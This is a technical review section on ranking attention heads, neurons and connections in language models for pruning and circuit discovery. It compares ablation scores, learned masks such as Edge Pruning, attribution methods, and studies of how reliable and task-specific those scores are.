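An ablation score measures the effect of removing a component, which a gradient only estimates. Researchers remove the component, run the model again and record the change in the task metric. This takes at least one run per component, and it tests each component with all the others still in place. Researchers can also judge components together by training a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each component to keep.

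### Causal Attribution Pruning

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, used ablation scores to compress two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining them. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), measures the effect of whole attention heads but removes single weights:

1. Take 128 or 256 problems from each of three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine several facts) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Divide them into three or five subsets.
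2. Set one head's output to zero and record how much the loss rises on each subset.
3. Take the median rise as the head's score, $\Delta_h$.
4. Do the same for every head, then rescale the scores so that they run from 1 to 10.
5. Multiply the size of each weight by the rescaled score of its head.
6. Rank all the weights in the model together and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero.

Steps 4 and 5 use the formulas

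$$I_h = 1 + 9\cdot\frac{\Delta_h - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}, \qquad S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot I_h$$

The median limits how much a few problems with large loss increases can affect the score. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 on three subsets, the mean is 0.73 but the median is 0.1. Sheth and colleagues say that the mean gave less stable rankings, though they give no figures.

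After rescaling, a weight of 0.02 in the most important head gets the same score as a weight of 0.2 in the least important one. However, those two heads alone set the scale. If removing one head raises the loss by 1 and removing most of the others raises it by less than 0.02, most heads get a factor between 1 and 1.18, and CAP ranks their weights almost entirely by magnitude. This may be close to what happened, because fewer than 20% of the heads in either model had high scores.

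CAP does not measure MLP weights separately, though they make up most of the model, so each gets the average factor of the heads in its layer. CAP also leaves out the activation norms that Wanda uses to protect small weights on very active channels.

The table compares the two methods. Each cell gives the result for Wanda and then for CAP.

| Model and sparsity | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
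|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, intact | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B, 10% | 59.5%, 71.5% | 65.0%, 65.5% | 68.7%, 74.2% | 8.37, 8.44 |
| Llama-3-8B, 20% | 72.1%, 65.4% | 60.5%, 63.1% | 43.9%, 70.8% | 8.70, 9.57 |
| Llama-3-8B, 50% | 1.7%, 0.5% | 51.7%, 6.9% | 8.5%, 30.1% | 55.6, 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B, intact | 42.9% | 64.3% | 55.2% | 6.20 |
| Mistral-7B, 10% | 46.4%, 45.7% | 65.1%, 65.3% | 34.0%, 34.2% | 5.83, 5.85 |
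| Mistral-7B, 20% | 43.6%, 44.4% | 63.8%, 64.8% | 34.9%, 33.4% | 5.89, 5.93 |
| Mistral-7B, 50% | 11.5%, 27.3% | 49.5%, 53.0% | 44.7%, 52.6% | 9.82, 10.5 |

At 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP was more accurate in nine of the 12 comparisons, but it led by a point or less in five of those nine. Its average lead was 3.4 points, or 1.3 without the ARC-Challenge result for Llama at 20%.

Some of these accuracies seem unreliable as measures of reasoning. Llama pruned with Wanda scored 12.6 points higher on GSM8K at 20% sparsity than at 10%, and Mistral scored higher on ARC-Challenge at 50% sparsity than at 10% with both methods. The test counted an answer only if the model's last line followed a fixed format, so a model could reason correctly and still score nothing. CAP's 6.9% on StrategyQA suggests this happened, because guessing "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time. Formatting could also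 account for part of the 27-point gap on ARC-Challenge.

Sheth and colleagues attribute Llama's collapse at 50% sparsity to the crude scores for MLP weights. But Mistral had the same kind of MLP scores, and CAP still beat Wanda on all three tests at 50%, so the MLP scores can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation scores either, because CAP applies one cut-off to the whole model while Wanda removes an equal share of the weights into each output. An and colleagues' tests of FLAP showed that the choice between these approaches can matter more than the score. Running CAP with every head's factor set to 1 would have shown how much the ablation scores add to plain magnitude pruning.

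### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.5 when at least one of heads A and B works, and 0 when neither does.

| Removed | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 0 |
| B | 3.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −3.5 |

Both heads have an ablation score of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. A researcher who ranks all the heads once and removes the lowest-scoring ones will remove both and destroy the behaviour. Measuring on more prompts wouldn't help, because each score is correct for a model in which the other head still works.

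In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers take over almost completely when the name movers are removed. The backups contribute little otherwise, so removing them alone should also do little damage, although the model needs one group or the other.

Greedy removal with rescoring partly solves this problem. The researcher measures every head, removes only the one with the smallest effect, and then measures the rest again. Once A is removed, B's score rises from 0 to 3.5, so B stays. But a complete ranking of the heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,440 runs per prompt, with 144 in the first round, 143 in the second, and so on.

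A version that needs less compute tests each component only once and makes every successful removal permanent, so each later test runs on the model as pruned so far. ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, tests connections this way. In the example, it would remove whichever of A and B it tested first and keep the other.

Neither version shows that the heads were redundant. The surviving head looks essential, even though the intact model would work without it. On IOI, a greedy search could discard the name mover heads because backup heads compensate for their loss. The resulting circuit would then rely on those backup heads, which do little in the intact model.

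Heads that cancel each other cause the opposite error. If head C raises the logit difference by 2 and head D lowers it by 2, removing either one changes it by 2, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A search that drops only components with small effects keeps both heads. Keeping them suits a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, which in IOI includes the negative name movers, but it doesn't give the smallest set of heads that can do the task.

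Gradient-based estimates of the effect of removing a single component also miss redundancy. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) compares one such estimate, a Taylor score, with CircAvg, which extracts a circuit of attention heads from an image classifier. Pruning without retraining reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 66.5% with the Taylor score and to 73.6% with CircAvg. In a second model, which matches images to captions, average accuracy over nine datasets fell from 73.7% to 60.8% with the Taylor score and to 71.9% with CircAvg.

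CircAvg also used a loss for recognising unfamiliar images, so its advantage may come from the extra data as much as from how it chose the heads. Fine-tuning removed the advantage. The fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers pruned with the Taylor score and CircAvg reached 80.7% and 80.2%, respectively.

### Learning a mask over every connection

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced a way to judge all of a model's connections at once. They freeze the model's weights and give each connection a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then receives the input

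$$x_i = \sum_{j}\left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right]$$

where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component $j$ in the masked model and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the connection, and a mask of 0 replaces what it carries with the corrupted value. If $y_j = 3$ and $\tilde{y}_j = 1$, a mask of 0.75 delivers 2.5. These in-between values let the researchers adjust the masks by gradient descent.

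Each training step runs a batch of 32 prompts and measures the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the full model's. Minimising this alone would leave every mask at 1, so the loss also includes a penalty for keeping connections. The number of masks above zero can't be used directly as the penalty, because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

To get round this, they draw each mask at random from a distribution that depends on a trainable number, $\log\alpha$. They stretch the drawn value to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clip it to between 0 and 1, so a mask can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a mask is above zero now changes smoothly:

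$$P(z > 0) = \sigma\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) \approx \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.58)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$ are the ends of the stretched range, and $\beta \approx 0.66$ controls how gradual the change is. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of connections kept.

Edge Pruning pushes the sparsity $s$ towards a target $t$ with the penalty

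$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

The team raised the target steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps and adjusted $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ during training to keep pushing the model toward it. They also needed a second set of masks, which can switch off all of a component's outgoing connections at once, because training with connection masks alone tended to stall at low sparsity.

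After training, every mask is rounded to 0 or 1. The cut-off is chosen so that the share of connections kept equals the average mask value. If the masks average 0.03, the 3% of connections with the highest mask values are kept.

Training the masks together handles the two-head case. Suppose the behaviour's strength is $\min(1, z_A + z_B)$. Masks of (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) all preserve it, but the last incurs the smallest penalty because only one mask is above zero. Masks of (0, 0) would destroy the behaviour and raise the KL divergence. Training therefore tends to keep one head, but the objective doesn't determine which one.

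Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity when they repeated the training with 12 random seeds. The circuits were almost equally sparse and equally faithful to the full model, but any two circuits usually shared only 50% to 70% of their combined connections. They also found connections that made no difference to the full model but some difference to the circuit. One explanation they suggest is that the circuit lacks backup components.

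### Edge Pruning against faster and slower searches

The team compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores connections from a single gradient. All three searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with a sparsity of about 96.6%:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
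| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning was far more faithful than either alternative. The ACDC circuit did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which Bhaskar and colleagues note would give a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grew with the amount of data because the number of training steps stayed at 3,000. Its lead in faithfulness was much smaller on the gendered-pronoun task and on a version of IOI with a single sentence template, where testing connections separately or estimating their effects may be good enough.

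In a harder test, Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two small transformers. These circuits were known in advance because a program called Tracr had compiled the models from written instructions.

They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B on a test of logical expressions. The circuit for one style of prompt had 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections and was 79.3% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

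A circuit with few connections can still involve many components. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* found that an Edge Pruning circuit for IOI with 95% of its connections removed still used 82 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and every MLP.

### Masks on heads and neurons

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* puts the masks on components instead of connections. Each component's output becomes a mixture of its clean and corrupted activations, as in Edge Pruning. The masks cover several levels at once: attention and MLP blocks, heads, and single neurons. If a block's mask ends at 0, everything inside the block goes too. Training minimises

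$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda\sum_i P(m_i > 0)$$

The faithfulness term is the KL divergence from the full model. The task term penalises the circuit unless the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin. There is no target sparsity, so the researcher controls the circuit's size through $\lambda$. The final rounding keeps a component if its $\log\alpha$ is above −1.58, the point above which its mask is more likely than not to exceed zero.

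On GPT-2 small, the method found these circuits:

| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 6 | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 3 | 98.4% | 0.337 |
| Greater-Than | 9 | 6 | 99.2% | 0.048 |

The Greater-Than circuit agrees well with earlier work. The only MLPs it keeps are those in the first two layers and those in layers 8 to 11, where Hanna and colleagues found that the comparison takes place.

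The IOI circuit agrees less well with the one Wang and colleagues identified. It has no attention heads in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, so it lacks at least eight of their 26 heads, including both previous token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10.

The choice of corrupted prompts may explain this. The corrupted prompts pose the same task with a different right answer, so a corrupted IOI prompt would still contain a repeated name. If that name appears in the same positions as in the original prompt, the corrupted activations still carry the correct position signal, which Wang and colleagues found to matter more than the name itself. The masks can then drop heads that carry this signal with little loss in performance.

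The circuit also gives the right name a larger logit advantage than GPT-2 small does. Its mean logit difference is 5.01, compared with 3.62 for an Edge Pruning circuit and the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in the full model. Removing heads that lower the logit difference could cause this, and the task term may encourage it.

DiscoGP, a related method that replaces removed parts with zeros, reached a logit difference of 8.75 with a KL divergence of 6.69, so its circuit does the task but its predictions differ greatly from the original model's. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* warns that training masks with zero or mean ablation can produce a new solution instead of finding the one the model already uses, and it uses corrupted activations to reduce that risk.

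Masking components takes much less memory than masking connections, because the model doesn't have to store every earlier output separately. Training on GPT-2 small took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning. The Edge Pruning time is identical to the one Bhaskar and colleagues published, so the two runs may have used different hardware. The method also ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU, where it removed 91% of the heads for IOI. In Llama-3.2-1B, runs with five random seeds selected nearly the same heads.

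### Attribution first, learned masks second

A quick score can shorten mask training in the same way that pruning shortens the search in Accelerated Path Patching. In the hybrid method of Gu and colleagues, EAP first removes connections with very low attribution scores. Edge Pruning then trains masks on the rest, starting from values based on those scores. They tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small at a sparsity of about 94%:

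| Method | Agreement with the reference circuit | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and gave nearly the same results. It kept all four S-inhibition heads, whereas EAP alone lost some at high sparsity. Gu and colleagues explain that these heads work together, so each scores low individually. The first stage, EAP, therefore has to use a generous cut-off, because the masks can't restore a connection that it has removed.

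The comparison doesn't show that the hybrid is better than Edge Pruning at finding S-inhibition heads. The hybrid may keep these heads because it trains the masks together, and EAP may only save time. The test covers only one task and one model, and the team did not tune the cut-off for the first stage.

### What each score costs

The table below gives the approximate number of passes per prompt, where $n$ is the number of components and $N$ is the number of steps over which a gradient is averaged. The figures in brackets are for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Those for learned masks are based on 200 prompts, batches of 32, and three forward passes (the full model, the corrupted run and the masked model) each time training uses a prompt.

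Training a mask takes more compute than removing 144 heads one at a time, but the number of training steps doesn't have to grow with the number of components. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections, and testing them separately takes one pass for each. This is why Edge Pruning, which trains a mask, needed only about a seventh of the time taken by ACDC, which tests connections one by one.

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Training steps |
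|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanda or FLAP | 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference score | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution with an averaged gradient | $N + 2$ | $N$ | 0 |
| Ablation score, each component once | $n + 1$ (145) | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation score, measured again after each removal | up to $n(n+1)/2$ (10,440) | 0 | 0 |
| Learned mask, Edge Pruning | 1,440 | 480 | 3,000 |
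| Learned mask, multi-granular node pruning | 1,500 | 500 | 3,500 |

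## How reliable and how specific task-based scores are

A task-based score should rank components similarly on a second set of prompts, and it should measure their importance to the task rather than to the model in general. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested both properties on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two are DeepSeek models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, and two are ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models. Each pair has one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

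### Which tokens to score

Mishra scored each attention head by how much the loss rose under mean ablation. The loss on the final answer is a poor basis for these scores, because a model that has just written "so she has 18 apples left" will almost certainly predict that the answer is 18. The loss on answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a typical probability above 99.6%. When Mishra deleted the reasoning from the text, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65. With the reasoning in place, removing most heads barely changes the loss, so the scores barely distinguish them. In the two DeepSeek models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance.

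To see whether this affects pruning, Mishra ranked the heads on 128 correctly solved problems, removed the lowest-scoring ones and tested the model on at least 500 new problems. Enough heads were removed to halve accuracy when the ranking used reasoning tokens. The last two columns show how much lower accuracy was when the same number of heads was removed using a ranking based on answer tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact accuracy | Points lost | 95% interval |
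|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The 1.5B models kept about half their accuracy when pruned using scores from reasoning tokens, but lost most of that half when the scores came from answer tokens instead. This loss appeared in all five resamplings of the calibration set for both models.

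The 7B results are inconclusive. Mishra ran only three resamplings, which for the DeepSeek model gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points. In a preliminary test on that model, removing one randomly chosen early head lowered the score by 45.4 points. A few such heads could explain the wide variation, because the result would depend on whether one of them ranked low enough to be removed.

Mishra attributes the damage to the near-zero loss on answer tokens, but a control experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Scoring answer tokens with the reasoning deleted gives a loss well above zero, yet pruning by that score did just as badly, ending up 27.6 and 35.9 points behind the reasoning-token score on the two 1.5B models. A simpler explanation for both failures is that the model has to write the reasoning itself in the test, and neither answer-based score measures which heads it needs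 for that.

The result is not evidence against Causal Attribution Pruning, because Mishra checked that Sheth and colleagues do not score answers this way. The IOI task also avoids the problem, because corrupting the prompt removes nearly the whole logit difference, which leaves a large effect to divide among the heads.

Mishra also ranked heads by the size of their query and output weights. Removing 40 heads by this magnitude score left the 1.5B DeepSeek model with 1.2% accuracy, compared with roughly 30% for the reasoning-token score. Magnitude did about as badly in the other three models. These results are more direct evidence for task-based scores than the IOI results of Faumi and Sumanathilaka, who compared magnitude only with random selection. But Mishra reports no random baseline for removing 40 heads, so we can't tell whether magnitude is worse than chance at that level of pruning.

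The audit's claim that perplexity hides the damage has weaker support. On the 1.5B DeepSeek model, answer-token pruning raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18 more than reasoning-token pruning did, making perplexity about 24 times higher. Loss and accuracy clearly disagree only on the 7B Qwen2.5 model, where answer-token pruning gave a lower loss but also lower accuracy, and the interval for that accuracy gap includes zero.

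### How small a unit can be ranked

The 1.5B DeepSeek model has 250,880 MLP neurons. Removing one of them changed the loss on reasoning tokens by a median of 0.000024, which is less than the 0.0001 that Mishra measured for a change the size of a rounding error. To test whether the rankings were reproducible, Mishra computed them separately on two halves of the calibration set and compared the results:

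| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single neurons is almost entirely noise. The smallest group that passes the audit's threshold of 0.7 has about 100 neurons, and larger groups stayed above 0.8.

Adding up the effects of removing single neurons does not reliably predict the effect of removing them together. Mishra compared the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons. The summed effects implied a lower loss for all 50 groups, but removing the whole group raised the loss for 45 of them. The group effect was also only about a tenth as large as the sum.

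Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, which could make both totals small but would not make them differ. Either the neurons interact, or the single-neuron measurements share a small bias that adds up over 100 neurons. We can't rule out a bias because those measurements are smaller than the rounding error. The models ran in a 16-bit number format, so higher precision might make it possible to rank smaller groups.

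The minimum also depends on the behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes much smaller groups for narrow behaviours, with nine neurons for the plural "-s", nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying from earlier text. These groups passed tests of whether they were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but the detailed experiments used only prompts on which they had passed. Predicting a whole passage of reasoning draws on many more neurons, so each one matters less.

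Attention heads are large enough to measure one at a time. In these models, each head writes its output through 128 channels, while a neuron is one of 8,960 in its layer.

### Stability with paired prompts

Scores based on clean and corrupted prompts vary too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched each connection in GPT-2 small and measured its effect separately for every input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when the effect was estimated from a single gradient.

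Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.5% of the mean. But even a small error can move a connection across the cut-off if many others have similar scores. When Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets and searched for a circuit in each, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, which is equivalent to two circuits of equal size sharing about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

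Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced part of this variation by changing how they average gradients. While EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ and $g^k$ are the activation and gradient at step $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted to the clean input. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 only in the second half of the path, while its gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives it a score of 0.5, although the activation never changes while the metric responds to it, whereas CEAP gives it 0. When the data were resampled, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with EAP-IG.

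Better averaging can't remove differences between sentence forms. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. This strengthens the case for ranking heads separately for each form.

The analyst's choices can matter more than the sample of prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the metric, the corruption and the threshold. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 200 overlaps it by only 5%. But the circuits also led to conflicting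 conclusions about where the behaviour is located, most commonly that it is mainly in early layers (41% of circuits) and next most commonly that it is in late layers (28%). Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference to these conclusions.

Mahale also found that the circuits are informative. Among circuits of the same size, two searches reached different conclusions 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits.

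### Subtracting general importance

In the last part of the audit, Mishra tested whether some components matter specifically for reasoning. Mishra ranked components by their importance on reasoning text minus their importance on matched text without reasoning.

For heads, the subtraction mostly added noise. The new ranking differed from the original reasoning ranking about as much as it differed from itself when computed on the other half of the data. This is a general risk of subtracting similar scores. If two scores have the same spread, each has a correlation of $r$ between halves of the data, and the two have a correlation of $c$ with each other, the reliability of their difference is

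$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, two reliable scores produce a difference with a reliability of only 0.5.

A second baseline used the reasoning text with its tokens shuffled, which preserves length and vocabulary. Subtracting this baseline gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.509 with the original. The overlap ratio for the top heads was 0.71 to 0.79, narrowly above the 0.7 limit that Mishra had set for calling the two sets separate.

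For neurons, Mishra removed the top-ranked groups and measured the rise in loss on reasoning tokens:

| Neurons removed | Highest after subtraction ("specific") | Highest before subtraction ("general") |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by 0.007 to 0.085. Anyone who wants to compress a model and keep its reasoning should therefore protect the neurons with the highest original scores. Mishra also concludes that reasoning-specific neurons are largely the generally important ones, but this does not follow from the table. The original score ranks neurons by how much reasoning depends on them, so removing the top ones should do the most damage to reasoning. Whether a set is specific to reasoning depends on how much its removal damages other abilities, and Mishra reports only the loss on reasoning. If,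 for example, removing the "specific" 1% raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.05 and removing the "general" 1% raised it by 0.60, the subtraction would have worked well.

Studies that measured performance on other tasks found that the effects were mostly specific to the target task. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that removing the 10% of neurons most relevant to a task reduced performance on it to nearly zero, while performance on other tasks stayed relatively stable. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) excluded neurons common to several tasks and found that the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. Christ and colleagues similarly removed mathematical ability with little extra damage to reading.

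*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports more mixed results. It compares the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit with the drop after removing the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits made of neurons, removing the task's own circuit caused a larger drop, by an average of 29.7% of the original accuracy. For circuits made of coarser components, there was no difference. Removing components that appeared in only one of two tasks' circuits damaged the other task about as much as their own, or more.

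Neurons can be more specific to a task than larger components, but their individual scores are much harder to measure.

### How far the audit applies to difference scores

Mishra's result applies most directly to methods that compare whole kinds of text, such as the neuron and weight rankings that contrast mathematics with reading. It applies less to contrastive FLAP, for two reasons.

How specific a task-based score is depends partly on how much the compared inputs have in common. Two indirect object identification (IOI) prompts can be identical except for one name, whereas text with reasoning differs from text without it in many ways besides the reasoning.

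The methods also differ in what they subtract. Mishra subtracted one estimate of importance from another, each with its own error. The main formula for contrastive FLAP subtracts activations, which carry no such error. The version in Andersen and colleagues' appendix subtracts overall scores, which is closer to what Mishra tested.

Even with minimal pairs, a score may not be specific to the task. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), methods based on activation differences tend to select neurons whose activations are large in general. A neuron whose activation falls from 100 to 98 has a larger difference than one whose activation falls from 1 to 0, although only the second switches off.

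Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested specificity with minimal pairs. They studied how five models grade text and used attribution scores to find one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for category labels such as yes or no. Setting the components shared by both circuits to zero destroyed the models' ability to grade. In four of the five models, it damaged general knowledge no more than removing the same number of random heads and MLP blocks.

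That standard is lenient, because removing random MLP blocks does a lot of damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared components and to 20% without random ones. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, falling from 79% to 18% without the shared components and to 56% without random ones. Minimal pairs can therefore find components that matter more to one ability than to others, but the model may still use those components for other abilities.

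### Task content and supporting computation

A component can matter to a task without carrying any information about it if later layers rely on its constant output. Removing the component lowers task performance, but swapping in its output from another prompt does not. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) used this contrast in *Beyond Importance* to separate components that carry task content from those that support the computation.

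They studied the 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. For each block $g$ they changed its output at the last token in two ways, either setting it to zero or swapping in the output from another prompt for the same task. They chose this donor prompt from the ten most similar to the original in logit difference and in how much each layer contributed to it. With $Y$ as the original logit difference, they computed

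$$ST_{\text{swap}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap},g})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}}(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{zero},g})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

and took the difference, $\delta(g) = ST_{\text{swap}}(g) - ST_{\text{zero}}(g)$. A positive value means that wrong content does more damage than no content, and a negative value means that the block's absence does more damage.

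A simple case shows why this works. Suppose that a block adds $\mu + c$ to the logit difference, where $\mu$ is constant and $c$ varies between prompts with mean 0 and variance $C$. Zeroing the block removes both parts, for a mean squared change of $\mu^2 + C$. Swapping leaves $\mu$ in place and exchanges one value of $c$ for another, for a mean squared change of $2C$. Therefore

$$\delta = \frac{C - \mu^2}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

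The same split between a constant and a varying part separates Wanda's score from FLAP's. A difference score, like FLAP's, ignores $\mu$.

On factual recall, the first MLP block had the largest swap effect of all 24 blocks and a $\delta$ of 0.103. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. When the team replaced this block's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to rank 95.

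To find out what the first MLP carries at the last token, researchers compared donor prompts that shared the subject, the relation (such as ownership or location) or neither with the original prompt. The swap effect was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The first MLP therefore mainly carries the relation at that token. Attention in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern and mainly carried the subject.

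Components' roles change with the task. On IOI, attention in layers 9 and 10, which contain the name movers, had strongly positive values of $\delta$ (0.446 and 0.237), while the first MLP had a negative one (−0.122). The MLP's value fits the damage Wang and colleagues saw when they knocked it out.

Guo and colleagues emphasise that standard methods miss the importance of the first MLP in factual recall. It ranked first when components were scored by swapping activations, but 11th by direct contribution to the answer, 9th by zero ablation and 13th by a gradient-based score. However, the zero-ablation ranking used the average drop in logit difference, in which rises and falls cancel, while the swap ranking used squared changes. With squared changes, the first MLP also ranks first under zero and mean ablation. Much of its jump in rank therefore seems to come from squaring the effects rather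 than from swapping activations. Michel and colleagues similarly found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging.

The mean-ablation check used to support $\delta$ is also weak. In the simple case above, mean ablation removes only $c$, which gives a mean squared change of $C$. This is always smaller than the $2C$ from swapping, so the contrast would be positive even for a block that mainly supports the computation.

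The team also tested keeping only the highest-ranked blocks and zeroing the rest at the last token. Each cell shows how accurately the model chose the right answer over a wrong one, followed by the share of the logit difference that remained. The intact model's accuracy was 91.2%.

| Ranking | 2 blocks kept | 4 blocks kept | 8 blocks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap effect | 70.0%, 79% | 75.4%, 50% | 81.6%, 76% |
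| Zero ablation | 57.4%, 26% | 78.0%, 45% | 81.4%, 64% |
| Size of output | 64.2%, 38% | 64.2%, 36% | 81.4%, 64% |
| Random | 59.5%, 27% | 63.1%, 36% | 67.7%, 40% |

With two blocks kept, the swap ranking retained the first MLP and the layer 9 attention block, and its accuracy was 12.6 points higher than with zero ablation (95% interval 6.6 to 18.6). With four or eight blocks, its accuracy was not clearly higher, though it preserved more of the logit difference.

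Guo and colleagues equate keeping eight blocks with removing 43.6% of the model's parameters. However, they zeroed the other 16 blocks only at the last token, so those blocks still processed every earlier token. Deleting their parameters would remove them at every position, which could do much more damage.
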